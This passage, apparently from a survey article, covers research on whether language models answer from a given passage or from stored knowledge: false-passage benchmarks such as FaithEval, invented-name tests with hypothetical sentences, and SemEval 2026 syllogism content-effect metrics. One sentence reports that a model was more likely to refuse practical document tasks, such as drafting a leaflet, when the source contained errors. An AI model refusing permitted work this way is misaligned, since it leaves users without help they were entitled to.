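When the original answer was a person, the model was more likely to answer with a famous substitute than an obscure one, though this effect was much weaker on questions with unfamiliar answers. Substituting a different type of answer had a stronger effect. When a name replaced a date or a number on questions close to the training data, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time.

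### Training on false passages

Longpre and colleagues also tried to reduce the models' reliance on memory. They made corpus substitutions in the training passages that contained an answer and added the edited copies to the training set, which made it 25% larger. The table shows the memorization ratio on edited passages and exact match on the original ones, both in percent.

| Test questions | Ratio before | Ratio after | Exact match before | Exact match after |
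|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 29.5 | 2.6 | 70.9 | 64.9 |
| New, familiar answers | 27.1 | 1.9 | 62.7 | 64.2 |
| New, unfamiliar answers | 1.5 | 0.0 | 32.9 | 40.0 |
| NewsQA | 9.3 | 0.6 | 21.4 | 25.8 |

The drop of 6 points on the training questions is expected of a model that has stopped reciting answers. The gains on unfamiliar answers and on NewsQA are better evidence of improved reading than the fall in the ratio, because they come from unedited passages, while the ratio was tested with the same kind of edit used in training. According to the literature survey in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024), such training does not easily carry over to conflicts created in other ways.

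### Noise, conflict and the wording of the prompt

The same paper tested 15 systems on five datasets. It separated questions a system could answer without a passage from those it could not, which filled the gap in the 2021 design. The researchers deleted the answer from each passage and had a small language model fill the blank with something else. In other passages, they inserted distracting words chosen to lower the system's performance.

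The table gives the accuracy of six older models on questions from SciQ, a multiple-choice science question set, that they could answer without a passage. In the last two columns, the false answer in the passage counts as correct.

| Model | Original passage | Distracting words | False answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 97.4% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 1.0% |
| RoBERTa | 99.5% | 20.0% | 73.4% | 17.0% |
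| BigBird | 99.1% | 36.7% | 75.2% | 11.0% |
| ALBERT | 99.2% | 55.0% | 69.4% | 20.0% |
| BERT | 97.4% | 56.5% | 63.1% | 29.8% |
| Longformer | 99.5% | 71.4% | 66.3% | 31.2% |

The three models that coped worst with distracting words were the best at following a false passage. The paper suggests that these models attend to everything in the passage, which hurts when it contains distracting words and helps when it contradicts their prior knowledge. The pattern is clear on SciQ but not on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, where ALBERT did worst on both tests and RoBERTa was the best with distracting words and close to the best with false passages. Adding distracting words to a false passage also raised BERT's accuracy on MedMCQA from 56.5% to 73.5%, which is hard to explain.

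The SciQ results also give a rough estimate of how much belief contributes to the loss in accuracy. The false passages lowered accuracy by 24 to 34 points on questions the models could answer without a passage, and by 18 to 27 points on questions they could not. Prior knowledge thus seems to account for only 6 to 9 points of each model's loss. The rest may come from awkward substitutes or from other parts of the passage that still point to the original answer. The split between known and unknown questions is imprecise, because a model that guesses correctly on a multiple-choice question appears to know the answer.

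If models neglect the passage, making it more prominent might help. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *It Is Not About What You Say*, tried this on nine language models with at most 13 billion parameters. In the main experiment, on four of these models, putting the passage before the question raised average accuracy from 36.4% to 49.9%. Marking the passage also helped sometimes. When the question came first, surrounding the passage with tags containing the word "emphasize" raised GPT-J's accuracy on Natural Questions from 33.3% to 69.0%, but surrounding it with asterisks lowered Llama-2's from 46.3% to 31.6%.

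Emphasis mostly helped with questions that the models could not answer without the passage. Putting tags around both the passage and the question raised Llama-2's score by 9.7 points on such SQuAD questions and by 3.3 points on the rest. The study used only unaltered passages, so it does not show whether emphasis would make a model follow a passage that contradicts the answer it would give without one. The scores are also rough: the program counted 58.1% of Llama-2's answers in one condition as correct, whereas a manual check of 100 of them found 82% correct.

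### FaithEval

Modern language models need no fine-tuning for this task, so an experimenter can just tell them to answer from the passage. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 models this way, all available by September 2024. The benchmark has about 1,000 questions with false passages, and separate tests on passages that lack an answer or contradict themselves.

The questions come from ARC-Challenge, a set of school-level multiple-choice science questions. A language model wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong option, such as the claim that wood is magnetic. The tested model was prompted to answer "using only the information provided in the context". A response counts as correct if it mentions the option that the passage supports.

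GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage. With the false passages, it gave the answer the passage supported only 47.5% of the time. People scored 95% on a sample, so the passages were clear enough to follow.

*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) lists the other models' scores and notes that more powerful models often do worse. GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.2%, while Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 75.7%. Size does not fully explain the differences. In five pairs of a smaller and a larger model from the same family, the larger one did worse in three (Phi-3, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1), equally well in one (Gemma 2) and better in one (Command R). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 73.9%.

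FaithEval also did not restrict the test to facts that each model had learned. A small model that hasn't learned whether wood is magnetic has less stored knowledge that conflicts with the passage, which may explain part of its advantage. Another possible explanation comes from Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* that methods for making models more factual can make them less faithful to the passage.

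How the false evidence is written also affects whether models accept it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts the swapped names of Longpre and colleagues with an experiment by Xie and colleagues, in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. It attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. Li and Zhou (2025), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, found that models accept a claim more readily when the passage paraphrases it than when the passage repeats it or adds details.

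### Results on models from 2026

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on FaithEval, the ConflictQA dataset from Xie and colleagues, and new passages on psychology, economics and health. A language model wrote each new passage by expanding a plausible wrong answer to an advanced exam question into a document. Luo and colleagues kept only questions that all five models reliably answered correctly without a passage, so every passage conflicted with something every model already knew.

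On every dataset except FaithEval, the models usually chose the false answer from the passage. The psychology passages misled them most often. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 relied on their own knowledge more than the others did. Luo and colleagues suggest that FaithEval's claims are easy to resist because they are obviously false. If so, a low FaithEval score is weak evidence of how a model will treat a believable error.

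These results can't be compared directly with the 2024 scores, because Ming and colleagues count the passage's answer as correct, while Luo and colleagues count the true answer as correct. There seem to be no published scores on false passages for models released after the five that Luo and colleagues tested.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tests reading more directly, by checking whether models report a document's claim as written. Claude Sonnet did so for about 99% of the documents that agreed with its beliefs, but for only 66.7% of those that conflicted with them. When it reasoned step by step first, the figures fell to 42.4% and 10.3%. In its reasoning, it tended to assess whether the source was credible, and often treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment.

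Reasoning lowered both figures by about 56 points, so it seems to have made the model less likely to accept documents in general, including true ones with surprising claims. On conflicting documents about safety, Claude Sonnet distanced itself from the source in this way 57.5% of the time, while no other model did so more than 7.5% of the time.

On a test made up entirely of false passages, as on the original SQuAD, a model can do well by copying whatever resembles an answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) introduces PFaithBench, which pairs each passage with a nearly identical one that lacks the information needed to answer. A faithful model has to answer from the first passage and recognize that the second is insufficient. Some of the pairs are about false claims, so the benchmark can distinguish reading from indiscriminate copying.

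### Reasons to distrust a passage

The answer "Germany" is historically correct, so counting it as an error may seem odd. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this problem for type swaps, writing that a model "may have good reason to doubt" the passage. They also see a possible benefit, because a model that ignores absurd substitutes is harder to mislead with planted misinformation.

*Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* argues the opposite, that a relevant passage should always take priority because the world keeps changing. This is a good argument for questions like who the current president is, where the passage may be more recent than the model's training data. It is much weaker for questions about the First World War, because a passage that says the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 must be mistaken, however recent it is.

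A better reply is that the correct answer depends on the instruction. A model asked what the text says should answer "Taiwan", whether or not the claim is true. If it is asked what is true, it should treat the passage only as evidence and weigh it against all its other information. FaithEval's prompt clearly asks what the text says, so the objection does not excuse GPT-4o's 47.5%. It also does not excuse Claude Sonnet's failure to report documents as written.

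The objection is stronger against the original experiment. Its questions were Google queries from people who presumably wanted the truth, and T5 received no instruction about which source to prefer. The training examples did not indicate a preference either, because the passage normally agreed with the truth whenever it contained the answer. The memorization ratio therefore measures which source the model used, but not whether that choice was wrong. Training on edited passages made the passage the preferred source by rewarding its answer even when that answer was false.

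That rule can also lead to errors. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a result by Sun and colleagues on tasks that call for the model's own knowledge. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when it also received a plausible text that conflicted with that knowledge. A model that trusted no passage would avoid this error but fail FaithEval. Asking a model for both the passage's answer and the true answer would show whether it can tell the two questions apart. The same approach could be used for disputed issues, but these often have no agreed true answer to compare with the passage.

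A model can also give both answers, for example by saying that the passage names Taiwan but the real opponent was Germany. FaithEval would accept this response because it mentions the passage's answer, while exact match would count it as wrong. Luo and colleagues argue that models should point out such conflicts, since users may not know that their document contains an error. In their multiple-choice test, only about a third of responses pointed out the conflict. For Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the conflict was identified more often in the reasoning than in the answers.

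Luo and colleagues also gave the models practical tasks based on documents containing false information, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the error more often than the other models, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse. The models pointed out nearly all of the least plausible errors but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which users may be least likely to spot. However, the models rated plausibility themselves, so the ratings may not match what an expert would find convincing.

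## Invented names and hypothetical sentences

A model that answers wrongly after reading a false passage may have misread it, or may have read it correctly but answered from prior knowledge. If the passage is true, the model can answer correctly from memory even if it misread it. To measure reading on its own, Basmov and colleagues added passages about things that do not exist. A model cannot have learned in training whether "Zorg" is a stew, so it has to get the answer from the passage.

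When a passage makes a false claim about a real subject, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model understood the passage. In the study, one model was given "The Deutsche Mark is the currency of Germany now" and answered "The Euro". It may not have understood the sentence, or it may have understood it and answered from its own knowledge anyway. Of the errors on plain false statements, 93% were abstentions and only 7% were answers from the model's own knowledge. A model that abstains when a one-sentence passage plainly contains the answer may well have understood the sentence and rejected it, but the score still counts this as a failure of comprehension.

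A model has no stored facts about an invented name that could supply the answer or contradict the text. "Zorg is a stew" is also a normal sentence once the reader accepts the name, unlike Auto-Locke's "Ranch is a lobe". Basmov and colleagues mention earlier work from 2015 in which researchers replaced names with abstract markers to keep world knowledge out of a reading test. Basmov and colleagues contributed a comparison of invented subjects with familiar ones, and varied the grammar of the sentence at the same time.

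Models have already seen some made-up names. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that names from published fiction have probably appeared in training data, and it excludes fictional words that exist in any natural language. "Zorg" would fail that check because it is Dutch for "care". It is also the villain's name in the film *The Fifth Element*. Neither association makes "a stew" a more or less likely answer, so the item still works.

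### Three relations to knowledge, six sentence forms

The test has 900 items in 18 sets of 50. Each set pairs one of six sentence forms with one of three kinds of passage: supported, contradicting or imaginary. A supported passage, such as "Bigos is a stew" (bigos is a Polish stew), agrees with what the model presumably knows. A contradicting passage, such as "Bigos is a cake", conflicts with that knowledge, and an imaginary passage does neither.

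The table shows the Zorg example in each of the six forms. The question is always "What is Zorg?", and the reply "None" counts as abstention.

| Form | Passage | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | Zorg is a stew. | a stew |
| Negation | Zorg is not a stew. | None |
| Expression of doubt | It is unlikely that Zorg is a stew. | None |
| Modal verb | Zorg might be a stew. | None |
| Conditional, statement in the "if" clause | If Zorg were a stew, people might eat it in winter. | None |
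| Conditional, statement in the "would" clause | If it were thicker, Zorg would be a stew. | None |

Basmov and colleagues call the modal and conditional sentences hypothetical because they describe a situation that may not be real. Only the plain statement establishes what Zorg is. The researchers used ChatGPT to help rewrite the plain statements in the other forms, then reviewed and edited each result. They did not change the questions, because "What might Zorg be?" would have an answer again.

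Each prompt included an instruction to give the shortest possible answer, copied from the passage, or "None" if the passage had no answer. When a reply was neither a piece of the passage nor "None", the program repeated the request, up to 15 times. The score was F1, computed with the official SQuAD 2.0 script.

A program that always replied "None" would be right on 750 of the 900 items. It would be wrong only on the plain statements, so a high score on the other forms means little unless the same model also does well on the plain statements.

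### Results for the imaginary passages

Basmov and colleagues tested LLaMA 2, Mixtral, one version of GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5. These all date from 2023, so the results describe an earlier generation of models.

Every model scored close to perfect on plain imaginary statements. Simple negation lowered most models' scores slightly and Mixtral's more. Expressions of doubt such as "unlikely" lowered most scores considerably, especially those of LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, though GPT-3.5 still did well. All the models did far worse on the hypothetical sentences, and modal verbs were particularly hard.

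The researchers read ChatGPT's wrong answers on the imaginary passages where the correct response was to abstain. In 94.64% of them, ChatGPT had ignored the negation, modal or conditional and answered as if the sentence were a plain statement. In one passage, the Zogloxians "would have fought for women's rights" if their society had been progressive. Asked what they fought for, ChatGPT answered "Women's rights".

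Belief can't explain this error, because nobody has beliefs about the Zogloxians. The model seems instead to be taking the shortcut of returning whichever words fit the question. The question "What did the Zogloxians fight for?" also contributes to the error, because it presupposes that they fought for something.

Errors on conditionals are harder to excuse than errors on modal verbs. A reader who may only reply "a stew" or "None" cannot answer "possibly a stew". After "Zorg might be a stew", the reply "a stew" could be a best guess, and some people might give it too, so the models may have understood modal verbs better than their low scores suggest. But a conditional sentence about what the Zogloxians would have done in a progressive society suggests that they did not do it, so "women's rights" is roughly the opposite of what the passage conveys.

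### Abstention that is right for the wrong reason

On plain statements, most models did best when the passage agreed with their knowledge and worst when it contradicted it. On hypothetical statements, every model except LLaMA 2 did best when the passage contradicted its knowledge and worst when the passage agreed with it. At face value, these models interpreted "may" and "would" more accurately when the passage contradicted their knowledge.

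Basmov and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation. A model could ignore the word "may" and abstain whenever the passage conflicts with what it learned in training. If the passage gives the Deutsche Mark as Germany's currency, such a model would find the answer "Deutsche Mark". That conflicts with the answer from training, the euro, so the model would reply "None", which is wrong because the passage gave an answer.

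Now the passage is "The Deutsche Mark may be the currency of Germany now". The model ignores "may", finds "Deutsche Mark", detects the same clash and again outputs "None". The answer is correct because the passage leaves the currency open, but the model reached it the same way as before, without understanding the sentence.

The table gives this imaginary model's responses for all three kinds of passage, with a made-up currency as the third.

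| Passage | Response in both forms | With "is" | With "may be" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported: the euro is / may be the currency of Germany | the euro | right | wrong |
| Contradicting: the Deutsche Mark is / may be the currency of Germany | None | wrong | right |
| Imaginary: the blorin is / may be the currency of Zoglox | the blorin | right | wrong |

Real models were less consistent. They responded to some of the modals, but did not always abstain when there was a clash. According to one passage, the actor Ryan Reynolds would have been married to Scarlett Johansson in 2012 given different romantic choices. When asked whom he was married to that year, a model answered "Scarlett Johansson", despite the conditional and the fact that Reynolds married Blake Lively in 2012. Such errors, in which the model copied from the passage regardless of its wording, made up 48.25% of the mistakes on supported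 and contradicting passages where the model should have abstained.

Memory also made some errors more likely. The models abstained less often on supported hypothetical sentences than on imaginary ones. So a model that read "The euro may be the currency of Germany now" was more likely to answer "the euro" than to answer "the blorin" in the parallel case, although both passages leave the question open.

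After a negated false statement, such as "The Deutsche Mark is not the currency of Germany now", models often detected that the passage had no answer but then gave "the euro", which is true but has no basis in the passage. Answers from outside knowledge accounted for 22% of all errors on the contradicting passages and were most common after negation. This helps explain why contradicting the models' prior knowledge raised scores on modals and conditionals but not on simple negation.

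Basmov and colleagues combine these patterns in a tentative account with two branches:

1. If the model decides that the passage contains no answer, it looks for one in its memory. When it finds nothing, as with Zorg, it abstains. When it finds something, it sometimes gives that answer instead.
2. If the model decides that the passage does contain an answer, it compares this answer with its memory. When the two agree, it gives the answer. When they differ, it tends to abstain.

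LLaMA 2 does not follow the second branch. When the passage and its memory differed, it was more likely than the other models to answer from memory, so hypothetical passages that contradicted its memory did not improve its scores. Such answers made up 30% of its errors. The researchers conclude that its scores differ because of how it handles these conflicts rather than its level of understanding.

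They present the account as a working hypothesis, and it rests on the models' replies alone. Repeating the test with the changed questions they avoided could check it. For example, given the sentence "The Deutsche Mark may be the currency of Germany now", the answer to "What may be the currency of Germany now?" is "the Deutsche Mark". A model that abstained on the original question because it understood "may" should answer this one, while a model that abstained because of the conflict would probably abstain again.

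### How averages mislead

The imaginary model in the table is right half the time for each kind of passage. Averaging over the two forms would therefore suggest that its knowledge has no effect on its reading, although a conflict with that knowledge changes its response to both forms. The scores also depend on the mix of items. The full grid has one plain statement for every five sentences that call for abstention. If the model behaved the same way on all five, it would score 17% on supported passages and 83% on contradicting ones, so it would appear to read better when it is less likely to accept what the passage says.

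A score on plain statements alone can mislead in another way. With one of two prompts, GPT-4 resisted false plain statements, which Basmov and colleagues write seemed to mark a notable advance. With the same prompt, however, it was affected again when the sentences were hypothetical. With the other prompt, its F1 on false plain statements was below 70%. The prompts differed mainly in how strongly they required an exact quotation from the text, and the stricter one worked better. A single figure for how faithfully GPT-4 reads would therefore depend on the choice of prompt and sentence form.

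Results also depend on what the experimenter counts as correct. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a study of small models, some passages replace the right answer with a plausible false one, and the model is supposed to abstain. Basmov and colleagues would count the same abstention as an error. The kind of task matters too. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflict had little effect when a task needed little knowledge of any kind.

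Comparing scores by sentence form and by relation to knowledge avoids most of these problems. Scores on the plain imaginary statements show whether the model can do the task at all. The drop from those scores to the scores on imaginary hypotheticals measures the difficulty of the grammar, and the differences between imaginary, supported and contradicting passages of the same form measure the effect of knowledge. But each set has only 50 items, so each item counts for two percentage points and a gap of a few points could easily be chance.

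### Three prompting remedies

Basmov and colleagues also tried to improve the results by changing the prompt:

- An added instruction told the model to ignore its own knowledge and answer only from the text.
- A two-step procedure used the same instruction and then asked the model whether the text contained evidence for its answer. If the model said no, the program changed the answer to an abstention.
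- Chain-of-thought prompting added "Let's think step by step" to the instruction, so that the model wrote out some reasoning before answering.

The instruction raised scores for most models, and the second step raised them further for most. But the models still did worse on hypothetical sentences than on plain and negated ones, and were still more affected by conflicts with their knowledge when the sentences were hypothetical. The gaps between supported, contradicting and imaginary passages narrowed somewhat, especially for GPT-4.

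These gains are hard to interpret. The instruction is meant to reduce reliance on memory, but the model has no relevant memory to ignore when the passage is imaginary. If it answers "a stew" because it missed the word "might", telling it to disregard world knowledge does not address the mistake. Any improvement on those items must come from closer reading or greater caution in general.

The second step can turn an answer into an abstention but never the reverse, so it cannot lower the score on items where abstention is correct. A model that said "no" at random half the time would still remove half of its errors on those items, but it would also lose half of its correct answers on the plain statements. The averages that Basmov and colleagues plot for the three remedies cover only the forms that call for abstention, so they can't distinguish better understanding from a greater tendency to abstain.

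The researchers suggest that models may be better at judging whether a text supports a given answer than at answering a question directly. That would fit the idea that the narrow answer format caused some of the errors, because a model asked to judge support can output that "might" is not evidence.

Chain-of-thought prompting beat the instruction alone for every model on 100 SQuAD questions. On hypothetical sentences that called for abstention, however, it helped only some models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, and made Mixtral worse.

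### Invented names in tests of newer models

No one seems to have published results for the full grid on later models. The closest study is *MemoReason*, which uses invented names in longer passages. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions for each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing all the names, dates and numbers. Hand-written rules kept each version coherent. For example, if an article reported 14 casualties, with 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers also had to add up.

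They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, every model scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the fictitious versions. Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest accuracy on fictitious passages, 92.3%, compared with 95.7% on the originals, so its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%.

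Invented passages thus affect scores, either because memory inflates the scores on real articles or because unfamiliar names make a passage harder to reason about. To test for recall, Tighidet and colleagues counted how often a model's wrong answer on a fictitious version was the answer from the original article. On reasoning questions, this happened in only 1.0 to 3.2% of errors. They conclude that models rarely recite a stored answer instead of reasoning.

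The low rate of stored answers on the fictitious versions doesn't show that a model relies on the passage when it recognizes the subject. A passage about an invented space program gives the model little reason to recall a date from Apollo, so a model that recites stored answers whenever it recognizes the subject could still give almost none of them here. The low rate shows only that the model rarely recites Apollo facts when the passage disguises the subject with invented names.

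Partly changed articles are more direct evidence about conflict between a passage and what a model already knows. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced names and numbers rose toward half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. If unfamiliarity were the only difficulty, the fully invented articles should have been the hardest. Mixing real and invented details seems to cause additional trouble, which supports Basmov and colleagues' decision to separate imaginary passages from contradicting ones.

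Some of the questions in *MemoReason* had no answer in the article. Models' abstention rates on these questions changed little between the real and fictitious versions, ranging from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 4.2. The earlier results suggested that models would abstain more often on the fictitious versions, where they have no stored answer to offer. However, the Zogloxian passages contain the tempting words "women's rights", whereas the *MemoReason* articles lack the information needed to answer.

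Extra reasoning did not close the gap between real and invented articles. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort, 4.35 at medium and 4.36 at high, and the differences between effort levels were not statistically significant.

### Hypothetical sentences in tests of newer models

*MemoReason* did not vary the grammar of its passages, but several other recent studies tested negation, possibility or counterfactual premises, mostly without a passage to read. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested models on each question with and without a word such as "not" or "never". The models often gave the same answer to both versions, which resembles ChatGPT's main error on the imaginary passages.

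*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) varies both the form of a sentence and the truth of the claim in it, much as Basmov and colleagues did. A user makes a statement such as "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether X is true or false. The study used 1,000 claims and 18 expressions, including "think", "was told" and "seriously doubt". Depending on the expression, average accuracy across ten models was anywhere from 50 points higher to 14 points lower on true claims than on false ones. With negated or doubting verbs, the advantage for true claims disappeared or reversed, so wording can still change how a model's knowledge affects its score.

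*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that only 9 of 29 models did better than random guessing on words like "might" and "probably". Most seemed to favor a fixed answer regardless of the logic. Accuracy differed by up to 64 points between negated and non-negated versions of questions with the same meaning. A model with a fixed preference for "None" would score very well on the hypothetical sentences about Zorg, for reasons unrelated to grammar or conflict.

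Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave models multi-step problems that required reasoning from premises that contradict the facts. The models often relied only on their parametric knowledge. Simple fine-tuning did not reliably fix this and often damaged the models' stored knowledge.

Reasoning may help more now than chain-of-thought prompting did in 2024. In *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, Andrieu and Sileo (2026) tested five recent models on modal logic, the formal logic of necessity and possibility. They paired problems that had the same premises and conclusions but different rules about possible worlds, so that the correct answers were opposite. When the models had to answer directly, four of the five did worse than a baseline that used only the rules. Turning on the reasoning mode of DeepSeek V4 Flash raised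 its accuracy from 4.4% to 88.1% on the same prompts. Formal problems with explicit rules differ greatly from sentences like "Zorg might be a stew", but the size of the gain suggests that the mixed results for GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are a poor guide to current models.

Five of the six sentence forms also require the model to abstain, and the evidence on reasoning is less favorable for this task. *AbstentionBench* (2025) concludes that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) argues that these models often detect internally that a problem has no solution but do not say so in their answers. A reasoning model might therefore correctly infer that the passage does not establish what Zorg is and still answer "a stew".

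## Syllogisms that cross validity with plausibility

Readers also have to work out what follows from a passage. Researchers can test this in language models with the four kinds of argument that Evans and colleagues gave to people, which combine valid or invalid logic with a believable or unbelievable conclusion. A model that judges only the logic should be equally accurate whether or not the conclusion is believable.

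Early results suggested that models fail this test much as people do. Dasgupta and colleagues reported human-like content effects in a 2022 preprint, which became the 2024 article by Lampinen and colleagues, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. Ozeki and colleagues found similar biases in 2024 with NeuBAROCO, another dataset of syllogisms. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) note in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* that the NeuBAROCO study traced the models' main weakness to the reasoning itself.

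SemEval is a yearly series of competitions for language-processing systems. In early 2026, its Task 11 required systems to judge whether a syllogism was valid, regardless of how plausible it was.

### One argument of each kind

The table shows four arguments from the task's data in simplified wording. Akinfaderin and Diallo give the two valid ones, and *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues, 2026) gives the two invalid ones.

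| Kind | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | All roses are flowers. No flowers are trees. | Some trees are not roses. |
| Valid, implausible | Some fish are penguins. All penguins are birds. | Some birds are fish. |
| Invalid, plausible | All cars are vehicles. No animals are cars. | No animals are vehicles. |
| Invalid, implausible | All roses are red. Some flowers are not red. | All flowers are roses. |

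A model with belief bias may accept the argument about cars because its conclusion sounds right. The argument is invalid, since the premises allow an animal to be some other kind of vehicle. The argument about fish tests for the opposite error, rejecting a valid argument because its conclusion is implausible. The conclusion follows because any fish that is a penguin must also be a bird.

The validity of the argument about trees depends on existential import, the assumption that every category has at least one member. In a world without trees, both premises could be true, but "some trees are not roses" would be false. Modern logic does not make this assumption, but the task uses Aristotle's logic, which does, so the argument counts as valid.

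A syllogism's validity depends only on its form. Each of its three sentences has one of four patterns: "all S are P", "no S are P", "some S are P" or "some S are not P". This gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The term that the premises share can be the subject or the predicate of each premise, which gives four arrangements and 256 forms in total. Only 24 are valid, so anyone who has identified a syllogism's form can look up its validity in a short table.

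The organizers made the form harder to spot by varying the wording. One training argument, for example, begins with the statement that not all canines are "aquatic creatures known as fish". They released 960 English training arguments, split almost equally among the four kinds, and tested systems on new ones. Subtask 1 used 191 English test arguments. Subtask 2 added irrelevant premises and also required systems to pick out the premises the conclusion needed. Subtasks 3 and 4 repeated these two tests in twelve languages: English, German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Portuguese, Russian, Chinese, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.

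### The content effect and the combined score

The organizers measured bias by comparing a system's accuracy on the four kinds of argument. The intra-plausibility content effect holds plausibility fixed and compares valid arguments with invalid ones. The cross-plausibility content effect holds validity fixed and compares plausible arguments with implausible ones. With accuracies in percent, the definitions are:

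- Intra-plausibility effect = (|valid plausible − invalid plausible| + |valid implausible − invalid implausible|) / 2
- Cross-plausibility effect = (|valid plausible − valid implausible| + |invalid plausible − invalid implausible|) / 2
- Total content effect = the average of these two effects
- Combined score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + total content effect))

On Subtasks 2 and 4, the average of accuracy and the F1 for choosing premises takes the place of accuracy.

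*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) gives the absolute values and the 0–100 scale. It swaps the names of the intra and cross effects, which doesn't change the total. SemEval's task page describes the ranking score as a plain ratio of accuracy to content effect, but the published results fit the logarithmic formula. One system had an accuracy of 99.48%, a content effect of 1.06 and a score of 57.68. A plain ratio would have given about 94, and it would be undefined for any system with no content effect.

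Suppose a model gets 95% of the valid, plausible arguments right, 75% of the valid, implausible ones, 70% of the invalid, plausible ones and 90% of the invalid, implausible ones. Its accuracy is 82.5%. The intra-plausibility effect is (25 + 15) / 2 = 20, and the cross-plausibility effect is (20 + 20) / 2 = 20, so the total is also 20. The combined score is 82.5 / (1 + ln 21) = 20.4.

The table compares this model with three simple strategies and with the students in the first Plymouth experiment.

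| Respondent | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | Accuracy | Content effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | 95 | 75 | 70 | 90 | 82.5 | 20 | 20.4 |
| Always answers "valid" | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 10.1 |
| Answers "valid" if plausible | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 8.9 |
| Tosses a coin (long run) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
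| Plymouth students | 92 | 46 | 8 | 92 | 59.5 | 65 | 11.5 |

A model that always answers "valid" ignores plausibility, and one that goes by plausibility alone has the most belief bias possible, yet their scores differ by little more than a point. Flipping a coin does far better than the students did, although the students could reason to some extent.

A simpler measure, the acceptance gap, separates these cases. It is the percentage of plausible arguments that a model accepts as valid minus the percentage of implausible ones, computed separately for valid and invalid arguments and then averaged. The gap is 0 for the model that always answers "valid", 100 for the model that goes by plausibility, 20 for the example model and 65 for the students. The cross-plausibility effect alone would also separate these cases, but it uses absolute values, so it doesn't show the direction of the difference.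 A model that is less accurate on all implausible arguments, perhaps because their sentences are odd, would therefore appear biased even if it had no tendency to accept plausible ones.

### When a high content effect is not belief bias

Akinfaderin and Diallo's system shows that this matters in practice. Five classifiers, each a language model with its own prompt, vote on every argument. If the vote is 3 to 2, the logic solver Z3 decides, using a formal version of the argument that a language model extracts from the text. They tested the system on held-out parts of the 960 training arguments and published its accuracy on each of the four kinds of argument. The last column of the table gives the acceptance gap calculated from those figures.

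| Version | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | Content effect | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote only | 95.9 | 96.0 | 90.2 | 91.9 | 3.39 | 0.8 |
| Vote with Z3 as tiebreaker | 95.6 | 93.8 | 94.5 | 93.5 | 2.85 | 0.4 |
| Z3 only | 50.5 | 53.9 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 26.28 | −2.1 |

Z3 on its own has a large content effect but no belief bias in the usual direction. It mostly has a strong tendency to answer "invalid". Akinfaderin and Diallo attribute this to extraction errors, which usually break the chain from premises to conclusion in a valid argument but rarely create one in an invalid argument.

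They attribute the tiebreaker's improvement to less content bias, but the average acceptance gap between plausible and implausible arguments was only 0.9 points to begin with, and it rose slightly to 1.4. The tiebreaker mainly made accuracy on valid and invalid arguments more equal.

Extraction may not explain every error either. Z3 wrongly rejected the argument about roses and trees, and Akinfaderin and Diallo suspect that the language model misread "under no circumstances". However, they set the solver to assume existence only for categories that are the subject of an "all" or "no" sentence, which includes roses and flowers but not trees. The solver would therefore reject the argument even if the extraction were perfect.

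### Chance differences

Kartáč and colleagues have a different criticism of the metric, that a model can show a content effect by chance. Suppose a model has the same true accuracy, a, on all four kinds of argument, and is tested on N arguments of each kind. Its scores on the four kinds will still differ slightly by chance, and because the metric uses absolute values, these differences cannot cancel out.

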